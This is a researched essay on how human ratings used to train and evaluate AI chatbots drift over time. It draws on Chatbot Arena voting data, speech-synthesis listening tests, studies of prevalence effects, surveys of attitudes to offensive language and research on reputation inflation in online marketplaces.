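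The source of the verdicts can change even if the list of raters does not. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that several contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers had been fired for using AI to do the work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) quotes one contractor as saying that colleagues use AI "all the time". Some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, so even a small percentage could be many people, but the report does not give the share of contractors who do this. Mercor, which employed two of the sources, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes offenders immediately, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Another contractor, who had trained models for several firms, admitted choosing answers at random or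 deliberately picking the worst.

When raters hand their task to a chatbot, the approval rate changes as it does with turnover, because the mix of judges changes. If human raters would approve 78% of a set of answers, but a quarter of them hand the task to a chatbot that approves 94%, the reported "human" approval rate is 82%. If the company behind the chatbot updates it, the verdicts of everyone who relies on it may shift on the same day.

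Estimates of how many crowd workers use language models come mostly from writing tasks. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The paper also cites an earlier estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers use such models to produce text. Rates could be lower for rating tasks, since choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing one. But detection is harder, because the researchers who noticed AI use relied mainly on writing style and unusually fast completion, and there is no writing style to examine when a rater only clicks on the better answer.

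Labels can change even when raters delegate only part of the judgment. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some annotators saw tags suggested by a language model, while others worked unaided. Those shown suggestions often adopted them, which brought the majority labels closer to the model's own. Language models also scored higher when they were evaluated against the assisted labels.

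The annotators who saw suggestions worked no faster than the others and failed about as many comprehension checks, so neither measure would have exposed the influence. The researchers provided the suggestions, so the experiment shows how AI advice can affect labels but not how many raters seek it out.

The resulting drift is independent of the rated AI if raters begin to consult another company's assistant for reasons unrelated to the rated AI. But if contractors ask ChatGPT to judge ChatGPT's answers, the rated system influences its own ratings.

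### Early and late reviewers

People who review products choose whether and when to take part, unlike paid raters, who judge what the vendor assigns them. Li and Hitt (2008), in *Self-Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, examined Amazon book reviews and found that early reviews tended to be too favorable to guide later buyers well. People who are keen on a book buy it first, and their tastes differ from those of later buyers. Average ratings can therefore fall even though the book is the same and no reviewer has become stricter.

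Godes and Silva (2012), in *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion*, separated the time a book had been available from the number of reviews that preceded each new one. Once they controlled for the calendar date, ratings tended to rise with the time a book had been on sale. But ratings fell with each additional review, even after they controlled for time, the book and the reviewer, so a change in who writes reviews can't be the only cause of the decline. One explanation they propose is that buyers make more mistakes when they rely on reviews by people unlike themselves, and then leave lower ratings.

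Similar selection can affect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings inside a chatbot and votes on Chatbot Arena, where people who joined at different times may have different standards. Selection can also raise approval. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users approve of a chatbot's answers, and half of the other 300 leave because they are dissatisfied. Approval rises from 70% to 82% (700 of the remaining 850). No one has changed their mind, but this drift is induced because the chatbot drove those users away. If they had left because their employer bought a different product for unrelated reasons, the same rise would be independent.

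### From a changed pool to a reward model

A newcomer who is equally severe toward all answers doesn't bias a reward model trained on pairwise choices, but one who weights the criteria differently can. Suppose generalists choose an easy answer over a more technical one 60% of the time, while specialists choose it 35% of the time. A pool that is 80% generalists chooses the easy answer 55% of the time. If the share of generalists falls to 40%, the pool chooses it only 45% of the time, and the majority preference reverses. In a Bradley–Terry model, the easy answer's score relative to the technical one changes from +0.2 to −0.2. A reward model trained on equal amounts of data from the two pools would score the answers about equally, although neither generalists nor specialists consider them equally good.

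Whether the change in standards is harmful depends on whose standard the developer wants. If the developer hired specialists because their judgment is better, the older data is the problem. But if a vendor lost its contract and the replacements were whoever was available, the new majority's standard has no more authority than the old one's.

There is little direct evidence for this last step. Zhang and Esposito measured reviewers' effects on scores without training a model on them, Pandita and colleagues simulated evaluations, and the news reports give numbers of workers. None of these sources tracks a reward model through a change of raters, so the size of any damage remains unknown. A developer could measure it by giving the same pairs of answers to departing and arriving raters, training a reward model on each group's choices, and comparing which answers the two models score higher. Using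 the same pairs matters because specialists usually arrive at the same time as harder prompts, which alone may change a reward model.

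## Rising expectations as AI systems improve

Raters who use AI outside work may become stricter as it improves, because an answer that impressed them one year may look ordinary the next. This may happen even to a well-rested rater who stays in the pool for years and never hands the work to a chatbot.

### Adaptation-level theory

The psychologist Harry Helson set out the main theory of this effect, adaptation-level theory, in a 1964 book. It holds that people judge a thing against a reference, the adaptation level, which pools their experience of similar things. As those things improve, the reference rises, and something that has stayed the same looks worse. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell (1971) called the result a hedonic treadmill, in which people's evaluations drift back toward where they started after an improvement.

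In a simple version of the theory, raters compare each answer with the average quality of the answers they have seen recently. If that average is 5 on a ten-point scale, an answer of quality 6 is one point better than usual. If better assistants raise the average to 7, the same answer is one point worse than usual. Every other answer also drops two points relative to the average, so the theory predicts harsher absolute judgments and stable relative ones. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory (1965) similarly predicts that an item's label depends on where it falls among the items the judge has seen. An answer may be rated "good" when it beats 70 of the last 100 and "poor" when it beats only 20.

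Chen and colleagues contrast adaptation-level theory with expectation-confirmation theory, a common account of satisfaction with software. In expectation-confirmation theory, users compare a product with what they expected of it. Drift in expectations formed this way would be induced by the rated AI rather than independent of it.

Many users, however, have used several systems. In late 2025, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*) surveyed 170 active users and found that 82.4% had used at least two AI chat assistants in the previous six months, with an average of 2.83 assistants per user. They recruited largely through technology forums, so the figure for ordinary users may well be lower.

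### Votes on pairs of frozen models

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on Chatbot Arena, where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site hides the models' names until after the vote. The study covers votes from May 2023 to mid-August 2024 in which both models were frozen (their versions did not change). Some were dated snapshots from a vendor, such as gpt-4-0613, and others had published weights, such as llama-2-70b-chat. The study excluded product names that could point to a changing model, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

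The overall share of "both are bad" votes can't answer the question, because the platform kept replacing weak models with stronger ones. Suppose voters reject both answers from a strong pair 10% of the time and both answers from a weak pair 30% of the time. With equal numbers of votes on each, the overall share is 20%. If the platform then retires the weak pair while voters become harsher on the strong one and reject it 14% of the time, the overall share falls to 14%, although the only pair left has lost approval. The study avoids this problem by comparing each pair with itself:

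$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot \text{Months}_t + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

The left side is 1 if vote $i$ on model pair $p$ at time $t$ rejects both answers, and 0 otherwise. The fixed effect $\alpha_p$ gives each pair its own baseline, so $\beta$ measures the monthly change in verdicts on the same two models.

The share of "both are bad" votes rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), against an average of 17.1%. For January to August 2024 alone, the estimate is 1.91 points a month. The simplest evidence comes from 14 pairs that each had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose for every pair between the two periods, and the combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

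But few pairs lasted that long. About 92% of the votes came in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that stayed on the platform for only about two months. The trend over the whole period therefore combines many short, overlapping histories. Among pairs with votes spanning at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

"Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over 7.4 months in 2024. Nearly all the additional ones replaced votes for one of the answers, while ties hardly changed. When voters picked a winner, they picked the model with the higher overall rating about as often in August as in January. The estimated trend in that share is 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the whole period.

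The ranking was less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell during the early months, when there were few votes and few models, reaching a low of 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. From December it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. Because the share pools all pairs, it could stay flat even if voters moved toward the stronger model in some pairs and away from it in others. A reward model would learn those reversals even though they cancel in the total. The result is good evidence that raters' standards rose more than the overall ranking moved, but weaker evidence that the weight they gave each criterion stayed the same.

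The models on the platform improved greatly overall. If a tie counts as half a win, a model from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so that share alone does not reflect the improvement.

### Prompts, serving and the interface

Harder prompts could also produce more rejections. To test this, Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags that a language model assigned to every prompt using the same criteria. With these controls, the rise slowed only to 1.63 points a month. It was 1.30 for easy, single-turn prompts in English, and between 1.52 and 3.75 in each of the seven most common languages.

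Even with details of the conversation added, these controls explain only about 2% of the variation in votes within pairs, so much about the prompts may remain unmeasured. The study estimates that if a complete set of controls could explain 2.6% of the variation, unmeasured differences would need to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole trend. If it could explain 10%, they would need to matter only 2.7 times as much. The log contains no prompt text, so it can't be used to check the trend directly by following identical prompts over time. A subset of frequently repeated prompts shows a similar rise of 1.61 points, but with a standard error of 0.96, this is compatible with no rise.

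Another possibility is that the frozen models' answers changed. A company can alter a system prompt or an output limit without touching the model's weights. Chen and colleagues checked answer length for 40 models, controlling for the opponent, prompt length and whether the prompt was in English, and only eight passed their test for stability. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct grew by 5.9% a month, and those from claude-3-opus-20240229 shrank by 3.2%. Changes in what people asked for might explain some of this, but freezing a model's version doesn't guarantee that its answers stay comparable.

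Rejections rose by 1.16 points a month for pairs in which both models had stable answer lengths, and by 0.97 for dated snapshots with stable lengths, a little over half the main estimate. These groups cover different models and months from the full sample, so the difference doesn't measure how much serving changes contributed, but it suggests that the lower figures are a safer guide to how fast standards rose.

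The website also changed during this period. Its public code shows 56 edits to the voting page, 11 of them large. Allowing for a jump at each large edit raises the estimate to 2.61 points a month, while allowing for a jump at all 56 lowers it to 1.03. The jumps at the large edits averaged 1.6 points in size, the same as at 36 arbitrary dates. The last week of the log is suspicious because traffic surged and "both are bad" votes rose by 8.7 points. Excluding that week gives a trend of 1.56 points a month. The size of the drift depends considerably on the method, but the drift was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis and statistically significant in 27.

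### Returning voters and newcomers

Turnover could explain the rise if enthusiasts voted first and sceptics arrived later. To check this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month. These voters' use of "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month compared with their own earlier votes. A stricter comparison, between votes by the same person on the same pair more than a month apart, found a rise of 2.30 points, but it used only 11,642 votes.

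This result alone doesn't show that expectations rose, because regular Arena voters may get bored with the site or better at finding mistakes. Controlling for how many votes each person had already cast reduces the rise from 1.90 to 1.50, so experience on Arena may account for about a fifth of it.

A voter's first vote cannot reflect fatigue or practice from earlier voting on the site. For each later month of arrival, a voter's first verdict on the same pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". Newcomers in August 2024 were 11.6 points harsher than those in May 2023. Later newcomers may be different kinds of people from earlier ones, but the within-voter comparison largely avoids this problem. An influence from outside Arena on both old and new voters would explain both results, whereas turnover and fatigue would each explain only one.

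A "voter" in these comparisons is an identifier that the platform derives from a network address. People in an office or a household may share one address, and a person who votes at home and at work may have two. Some of the change "within a voter" could therefore come from one person replacing another at the same address, although the newcomers would have to be stricter than the people they replaced.

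The drift was also common to most models. Of the 18 frozen models with the most data, 17 showed a significant rise in rejections on their own pairs, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Chen and colleagues then estimated the monthly changes for each model from pairs that did not include it. Subtracting these changes reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month. If each model had deteriorated for its own reasons, the other models' pairs would not have predicted its decline so well. But prompts that became harder for every model in ways the tags missed would also produce a shared decline, without any change in the voters.

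It is hard to say how much of the rise was independent of the models being judged, because voters may have used some of them elsewhere. Someone who chatted with GPT-4 every day might have tired of its particular habits. But rejections rose faster for pairs of open-weight models (2.12 points a month) than for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots (1.41). If voters were tiring of particular models, rejections should have risen faster for the commercial ones, which voters probably used more outside Arena. The comparison is rough, because voters also rejected the open-weight pairs more often from the start.

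### Why the cause remains an inference

Nobody recorded which other AI systems the voters used. Chen and colleagues infer the role of better AI from timing, but the timing can't show whether better AI was the cause, because the average rating of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line (its correlation with calendar time was .99). Anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as public knowledge of chatbots' typical errors, would fit the votes equally well.

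Sudden improvements might have provided a better test, but the results are mixed. Rejections fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo arrived in April 2024 and rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived that May. Voters also did not become measurably harsher in the vote after they met a strong model. Rejections fell by 0.11 points for every 100 rating points of the better model in the previous comparison, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adaptation-level theory can accommodate this, because one more encounter should barely move a reference built from long experience. But a theory that predicts no visible response to single events is hard to confirm without an experiment.

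The proposed experiment would give people either a stronger or a weaker AI for matched tasks, then have everyone rate the same saved answers. It would also need participants more typical than Arena's users, who chose to spend time comparing chatbots. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards kept rising at the same rate afterwards.

### An experiment that changed expectations

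Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, manipulated people's expectations by describing a model to them, not by giving them experience of better AI. Each of the 162 participants used one of six models from the GPT and Claude families to create an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, they saw a page that described either their actual model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. A participant might read about GPT-5 and then unknowingly work with GPT-3.5.

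Before the tasks, participants who had read about a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one. After the tasks, the first group lowered its ratings and the second raised them, but a gap remained. The quality of the work depended on the model participants actually used, and the description made no significant difference to it.

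People who expected more from the model gave it higher ratings even after using it, so the label moved their ratings toward the expectations it set. This doesn't fit a simple account in which higher expectations lead to lower ratings. The predicted disappointment appears only in how ratings changed. Participants who felt that the model had fallen short of their expectations revised their impressions downward, and the measured quality of their work did not predict the revision. Both the disappointment and the changed impressions were self-reported, so the link between them doesn't prove that one caused the other.

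A belief about one model is also different from a standard for all models. Arena hides model names, which should remove most of the effect of reputation, so Morabito and colleagues' result doesn't explain the votes there. It is more relevant to ratings inside a branded product, where users may rate a chatbot lower as it loses its reputation as the best available, even if its answers and their general standards have not changed.

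### Old synthetic voices beside new ones

Speech researchers have a longer record of people rating machines that were improving. They usually have listeners score each recording from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), then average the scores into a mean opinion score. Because they kept the recordings, they could later ask new listeners to rate the same ones. Unlike the Arena votes, this holds the output fixed.

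In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) collected recordings from nine competitions held between 2008 and 2020, added some newer systems, and had 304 people rate them all. For each competition, the systems' new scores correlated with the originals at 0.91 or above, but the scores themselves typically differed by between 0.23 and 0.77 points. Listeners ordered the systems much as earlier listeners had but used the scale differently. These figures give the size of the differences but not their direction, so they don't show that standards had risen. The new listeners were also Japanese, whereas the recordings were in English.

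People tend to use the whole rating scale whatever they hear, which is called range-equalizing bias. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) revisited a 2021 listening test of 187 systems, counting natural speech. The new tests used only the top 93, 46, 23 or 11 systems, with different listeners each time. In the 2021 test, nobody gave any of the top 11 systems a score of 1, but listeners who heard only those 11 gave many scores of 1. The largest drop in a system's average score was 1.28 points, from 4.12 to about 2.8.

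Some of that drop may have had causes other than comparison with stronger systems. The new listeners were native English speakers, unlike those in 2021, and a system that made the top 11 partly by luck would tend to score lower on any second test. But the same system dropped by 0.89 points in the test of 23 systems and by 1.28 in the test of 11. Both tests used native English speakers, so language can't explain the additional 0.39 points, though chance might explain some of it because the smaller test had only 24 listeners. Listeners also kept some absolute sense of quality, since even those who heard only the best systems gave high scores more often than low ones.

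A test that Cooper and Yamagishi describe comes closer to what happens as technology advances. Researchers played listeners recordings from three systems in a 2013 competition alongside recordings from four modern ones. The old systems' scores fell by a full point. Their order stayed the same, but one of the differences between them was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that comparisons based on separate scores have a limit. If the old systems all score near the bottom of the scale, it is harder to tell which is better. Asking listeners to choose directly between two old recordings might avoid this.

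Published scores for Tacotron 2, a speech system, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that this may be partly because the later tests compared it with stronger systems, but they warn that the three tests also differed in almost every other respect.

The speech experiments show a contrast effect within a single session, whereas the Arena votes show no effect of the previous comparison. These results are compatible, since dozens of recordings from strong systems give a listener much more to adapt to than one strong answer does. Neither shows how long an effect lasts. Listeners who scored a 2013 voice harshly beside modern ones might have scored it higher if they had heard it alone the next day.

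### When bad answers become rare

Raters could also become stricter because bad answers have become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some participants, blue dots became rare after the first 200, and these participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Participants who saw the same mix throughout did not change how they judged the dots.

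The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, and paid some of them for consistency. It reversed when blue dots became more common. A similar effect appeared in more complicated judgments. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. People who played members of an ethics board began to reject ambiguous research proposals once clearly unethical ones had become scarce.

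A rater who looks for bad answers could do the same. If improvements remove most of the plainly wrong answers, the rater may start calling vague or overlong ones bad. The share of answers rated bad would then stay up while the answers improved, as it did on Arena, but anything else that raised raters' standards would have the same result.

Whether this drift is independent depends on which system made bad answers rare. A rater who sees answers from many companies may change standards because the rated system's rivals improved. If the rated system's own improvement made bad answers rare, that system induced the drift, even though it did nothing to flatter or persuade anyone. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) raises this possibility for automatic classifiers, which can change the mix of items that people then judge.

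Other research had found the opposite effect. Airport screeners and radiologists, for example, tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that the direction can depend on whether people get feedback on their answers. They repeated the dot task with the share of blue dots falling from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as before, but they called fewer blue when they got feedback after every dot.

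Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation based on what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people notice that they keep answering "no" and may compensate by answering "yes" more often. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious. Preference raters usually work without such feedback.

Raters' category of "bad" may not widen much as AI systems improve. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested novices and medical professionals on identifying cancerous blood cells. Feedback made both groups more reluctant to identify a cancerous cell when such cells were rare, but without feedback there was little or no shift. *How one block of trials influences the next* found only a weak widening for images of skin lesions. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence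 effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such studies and notes that withholding feedback removed the usual caution without reliably reversing it. Categories seem to widen most reliably when they have no clear external standard, as with "blue" or "unethical", and "unhelpful" is probably closer to those than to "cancerous".

Evidence from text annotation is thin. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators marked the small share of sentences they found annoying. One annotator felt increasingly annoyed during the work, but the rate at which that person marked sentences showed no net change. Another marked more sentences in the second batch than in the first, but did the batches on different days. The project is too small to settle anything, though it does show that raters' impressions of their own drift can be wrong.

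Feedback can shift a rater's threshold. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform. Workers looked for cancerous cells, and a third of the images were quality checks that revealed the right answer afterwards. In every condition, 20% of the remaining images showed cancerous cells. When the checks had the same 20% share, individual workers missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half the checks were cancerous, workers missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

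The shift carried over to models that Epping and colleagues trained on the workers' combined labels. The yes-or-no labels from the 20% condition missed 28% of cancerous cells, and models trained on them missed 24%. Models trained on labels from the balanced condition missed fewer. A vendor that changes the mix of its quality checks could therefore alter both its raters' verdicts and a model trained on them, even if the items to be labeled stay the same. The models in this experiment were image classifiers with a correct answer to learn, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be for a reward model.

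### When users say that a model got worse

Users of almost every widely used chatbot complain that it has deteriorated. Sometimes they are right, but rising expectations can also explain the complaints. On Arena, rising expectations alone would be enough to make an unchanged model look worse every month.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2024), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT. According to the Chatbot Arena study, they found that the two versions behaved differently on several tasks. Users who thought the product had changed between those months were right, though it had not necessarily gotten worse.

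Quality can also fall without a new version. In August 2025 users began to report poor answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed them to three infrastructure bugs that had intermittently degraded responses between August and early September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests had gone to the wrong servers and some outputs contained stray characters or broken code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the users' complaints had at first looked like normal variation in performance.

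Faults of this kind leave a different pattern from rising expectations. A status notice that Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status* describes two bugs. One affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Both were limited to particular models and dates, whereas the Arena drift climbed in most months and appeared on nearly every model with enough votes to test.

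Both explanations may apply to the same wave of complaints. According to the notice, the first bug affected only a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests, so some people who complained that month may never have received a degraded answer. Others did receive one, and a company that attributed every complaint to rising expectations would have had no reason to look for the bugs.

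## Changing social norms and rating conventions

A rater who gave a chatbot's joke about foreigners three stars in 2021 might score it differently today, even without expecting more of AI. Social norms may have changed, so that people find such jokes less acceptable. The rating convention may have changed, so that raters now treat three stars as a failing grade and express the same opinion with a different number. The developer may also have rewritten its guidelines to say that such jokes get one star, and written instructions can override both norms and conventions.

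### Judgments of the same words

Broadcasting regulators provide some of the longest-running evidence on norms. They repeatedly ask the public about the same offensive words, and none of the respondents were rating an AI.

New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority (BSA) has surveyed attitudes to offensive language for more than 25 years. In 2018, BSA's *Language That May Offend in Broadcasting* reported that traditional strong swear words were still the least acceptable. Three years later, racial and cultural insults dominated the top seven places in the ranking of unacceptable words, according to *Acceptability of words in broadcasting*, a summary by the country's advertising regulator, ASA. Attitudes to the F-word had relaxed, according to BSA's *Audiences less tolerant of racial or cultural slurs, more relaxed over F-word*, which reported on the survey of 1,505 adults.

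The next survey, in late 2025, found that attitudes had hardened more broadly. BSA's *Public views on offensive language harden, racial slurs least accepted* reports that more than half of the 26 terms tested in both years had become less acceptable, and that the share of people who called the N-word totally unacceptable rose from 65% to 70%. Tolerance was still fairly high compared with earlier decades, so norms had not moved steadily in one direction.

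British attitudes shifted similarly. In 2016 the regulator Ofcom found audiences less tolerant than ever of racist and discriminatory language (WiredGov, *Ofcom explores latest attitudes to offensive language*, 2016). By 2021 audiences were generally more relaxed about most swearing but more concerned about discrimination (Ofcom, *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio revealed*, 2021).

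When swearing becomes more acceptable and slurs less so, the change resembles a shift in how raters weight their criteria. A rater choosing between a crude answer and a bigoted one may choose differently afterwards. The hardening of attitudes in New Zealand in 2025 looks more like a move to stricter standards overall, although it did not extend to every term.

These surveys are limited even as evidence about the public. Each one uses a new sample, and BSA (2025) warns that weighting reduces bias only for the characteristics used in the weights. The list of words changes slightly, which alone can alter a ranking. Respondents also judge words in broadcasts, whereas someone rating an AI usually judges a whole answer, in which an offensive word may be a quotation or part of an explanation. A developer therefore can't use the percentages to measure how far its own ratings have moved, but they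 do show that the public's verdict on a fixed item can change within four years.

Differences between generations are weaker evidence. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), people over 60 rated the same online comments as more offensive than middle-aged people did. If younger people keep their present tolerance as they age, the average rater will gradually become more lenient. But if people become easier to offend as they get older, the average may not move. Data from a single year can't distinguish these possibilities. The paper also suggests another explanation, that older people may be less used to the way people write on Reddit.

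### When the words change too

*HALTT* (2026), which describes a historical lexicon of hateful terms, cites studies in which hate speech classifiers performed much worse on text written long before or after their training data. This doesn't establish that people now judge hate speech differently, because a classifier would also perform worse if people judged exactly as before and hateful writers had adopted new words.

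A researcher could separate drift in annotators' standards from other causes of the classifiers' decline by having today's annotators relabel the old texts as anchor items. None of these studies reports such a test, so the decline is poor evidence that standards have drifted.

The same text can acquire a new meaning over time. *Hatevolution* (2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult in Britain. Someone who now marks an old comment containing the word as abusive may understand the comment differently from the original annotator without being any stricter about abuse. Other words keep their meaning but become more hurtful, as some terms for Asian people did during the coronavirus pandemic. Both changes produce drift, but only in the second have people become less tolerant of what the text says.

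### Reputation inflation

Scores can also rise because raters in general become more generous. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen in all five online marketplaces they examined. In the marketplace for which they had the most detailed records, where employers hire freelancers for remote work, the share of jobs that earned a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

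Better freelancers or better matching might have made employers happier. To separate greater satisfaction from lower standards, Filippas and colleagues used a second measure of satisfaction that was less prone to inflation, the comments employers wrote alongside their scores. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. Its prediction for a later comment estimates how many stars an equally satisfied employer would have given in the early period. If the actual score is higher than the prediction, the difference is inflation.

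In an April 2020 draft, the average score rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, while the average predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. The rise then divides as follows:

$$\underbrace{4.86 - 3.96}_{\text{total: }0.90} = \underbrace{(4.25 - 3.96)}_{\text{greater satisfaction: }0.29} + \underbrace{(4.86 - 4.25)}_{\text{lower standards: }0.61}$$

Lower standards account for about 68% of the increase. The abstract of the published article says only that they explain "much of" it, and an earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the figure at 35–45%. The estimate depends on the details of the method, but even the lowest one attributes more than a third of the increase to lower standards.

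Filippas and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds on inflation because comments may inflate as well. If "great" now describes work that employers used to call "good", the model counts some inflation as satisfaction. But the method can also overestimate inflation. Comments reveal satisfaction imperfectly, so a model trained on early reviews will tend to predict scores near the early average. If employers really became much happier, the model might capture only part of the improvement, and the rest would look like lower standards. The researchers acknowledge in their draft that the bound fails if the model underpredicts later scores, and they report similar results with other training periods and algorithms.

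In a simpler comparison that uses no model, employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Unless "terrible" had become a milder word, employers in 2015 were giving one more star for work they thought was equally bad.

### What employers said in private

For a time the marketplace also asked employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. About 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, yet fewer than 4% of employers in the same period publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Almost no employers praised a freelancer in private and gave a bad score in public.

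From June 2014 to early 2015, employers' average private scores fell while their public scores for the same jobs rose slightly. Employers were apparently becoming less satisfied, which the public scores did not reflect.

Filippas and colleagues attribute the gap to the cost of giving a bad score. Let $b$ be the benefit an employer gets from telling the truth, $\Delta w$ the earnings that a freelancer loses because of bad feedback, and $c$ the fraction of that loss that the employer feels, whether from guilt or from fear of a complaint. After bad work, the employer gives a good score anyway if

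$$b \le c\,\Delta w$$

Suppose an employer values honesty at $2, a bad score would cost the freelancer $50, and the employer feels a tenth of that loss. Honesty then costs the employer $5, which is more than the $2 it is worth, so the employer inflates the score. If nobody else will see the score, the freelancer loses nothing ($\Delta w = 0$) and the employer tells the truth.

Employers' reluctance to harm freelancers explains why scores are high, but does not by itself explain why they rise. As five stars become normal, four stars begin to look like a warning, so an employer who would once have given four now hesitates. But in the formal model, which has only a good score and a bad one, a good score is worth less as more employers misreport, so a freelancer loses less by getting a bad one. Inflation should therefore be fast at first and then level off, much as it did in this marketplace,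 where the average rose by about 0.53 stars in 2007 alone.

In March 2015 the platform announced that it would start publishing averages of the private scores. It updated each average only after five new ratings, so that freelancers could not tell who had given them a low score. Private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of written comments changed little. Since employers had little reason to fear retaliation from individual freelancers, the result suggests that they mainly wanted to avoid harming freelancers. Some may still have feared a more general backlash.

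### Whether the pressure applies to raters of an AI

A chatbot has no earnings to lose, so in the model $\Delta w$ is zero and a rater with any reason to be honest will be honest. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where ratings are less personal, and note that scores for products on Amazon and restaurants on Yelp are more spread out. On Chatbot Arena, verdicts became harsher over time, so any reluctance raters had to harm a chatbot was too weak to prevent this.

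Sympathy could still affect ratings when a rater connects the answer with a person. For example, a rater may know that another contractor wrote it, or may work for the company that built the chatbot and worry about colleagues. Some users also grow attached to a chatbot and might hesitate to mark it down. A developer could test for this by telling a random half of its raters that low scores may lead to the model's withdrawal, then comparing the two groups' ratings of the same answers.

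Low scores can take more effort to give, even when they harm nobody. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* mentions a plan to make passengers explain any rating below five stars. A chatbot's feedback form creates the same kind of extra work if it asks for a reason only after a bad rating. Adding such a question could immediately raise approval.

Raters can also learn a convention from one another. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* examined how reviewers change as they get used to an online platform and found that newcomers, who had not yet learned its conventions, were less likely to inflate their ratings. AI raters who share a forum or a supervisor could similarly come to agree that "4" means "bad". Newcomers to such a project would seem harsh until they learned this, even if they thought as highly of the answers as everyone else.

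Raising every score equally would preserve the order of the answers, except that scores on a five-star scale can't go above five. When 33% of ratings are five stars, two ratings picked at random are both five stars about 11% of the time. When 85% are, this happens about 72% of the time. A developer who derives comparisons from separate scores would then find mostly ties, including between answers that raters would easily tell apart side by side.

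### Rewritten guidelines

Suppose raters approve 800 of a fixed set of 1,000 answers, including 120 that give medical advice without suggesting a doctor. On 1 June the developer adds a rule that such answers are unacceptable, and approval drops from 80% to 68% in a day. On a chart, this would look as if raters had suddenly changed their minds, although every rater may still think the 120 answers are fine. If the developer instead sends the rule to one vendor after another over two months, approval falls gradually, which looks even more like a real shift in opinion.

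Guidelines change during AI projects, as the contractor Victoria found, but Victoria's account doesn't include ratings from before and after a revision. Hate speech labels can depend heavily on how the guidelines define the term. For *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018), researchers wrote their guidelines in several steps, and annotators still disagreed about the requirement that hate speech target a specific group. Clarifying that requirement would change the labels of borderline sentences without changing what annotators thought of them.

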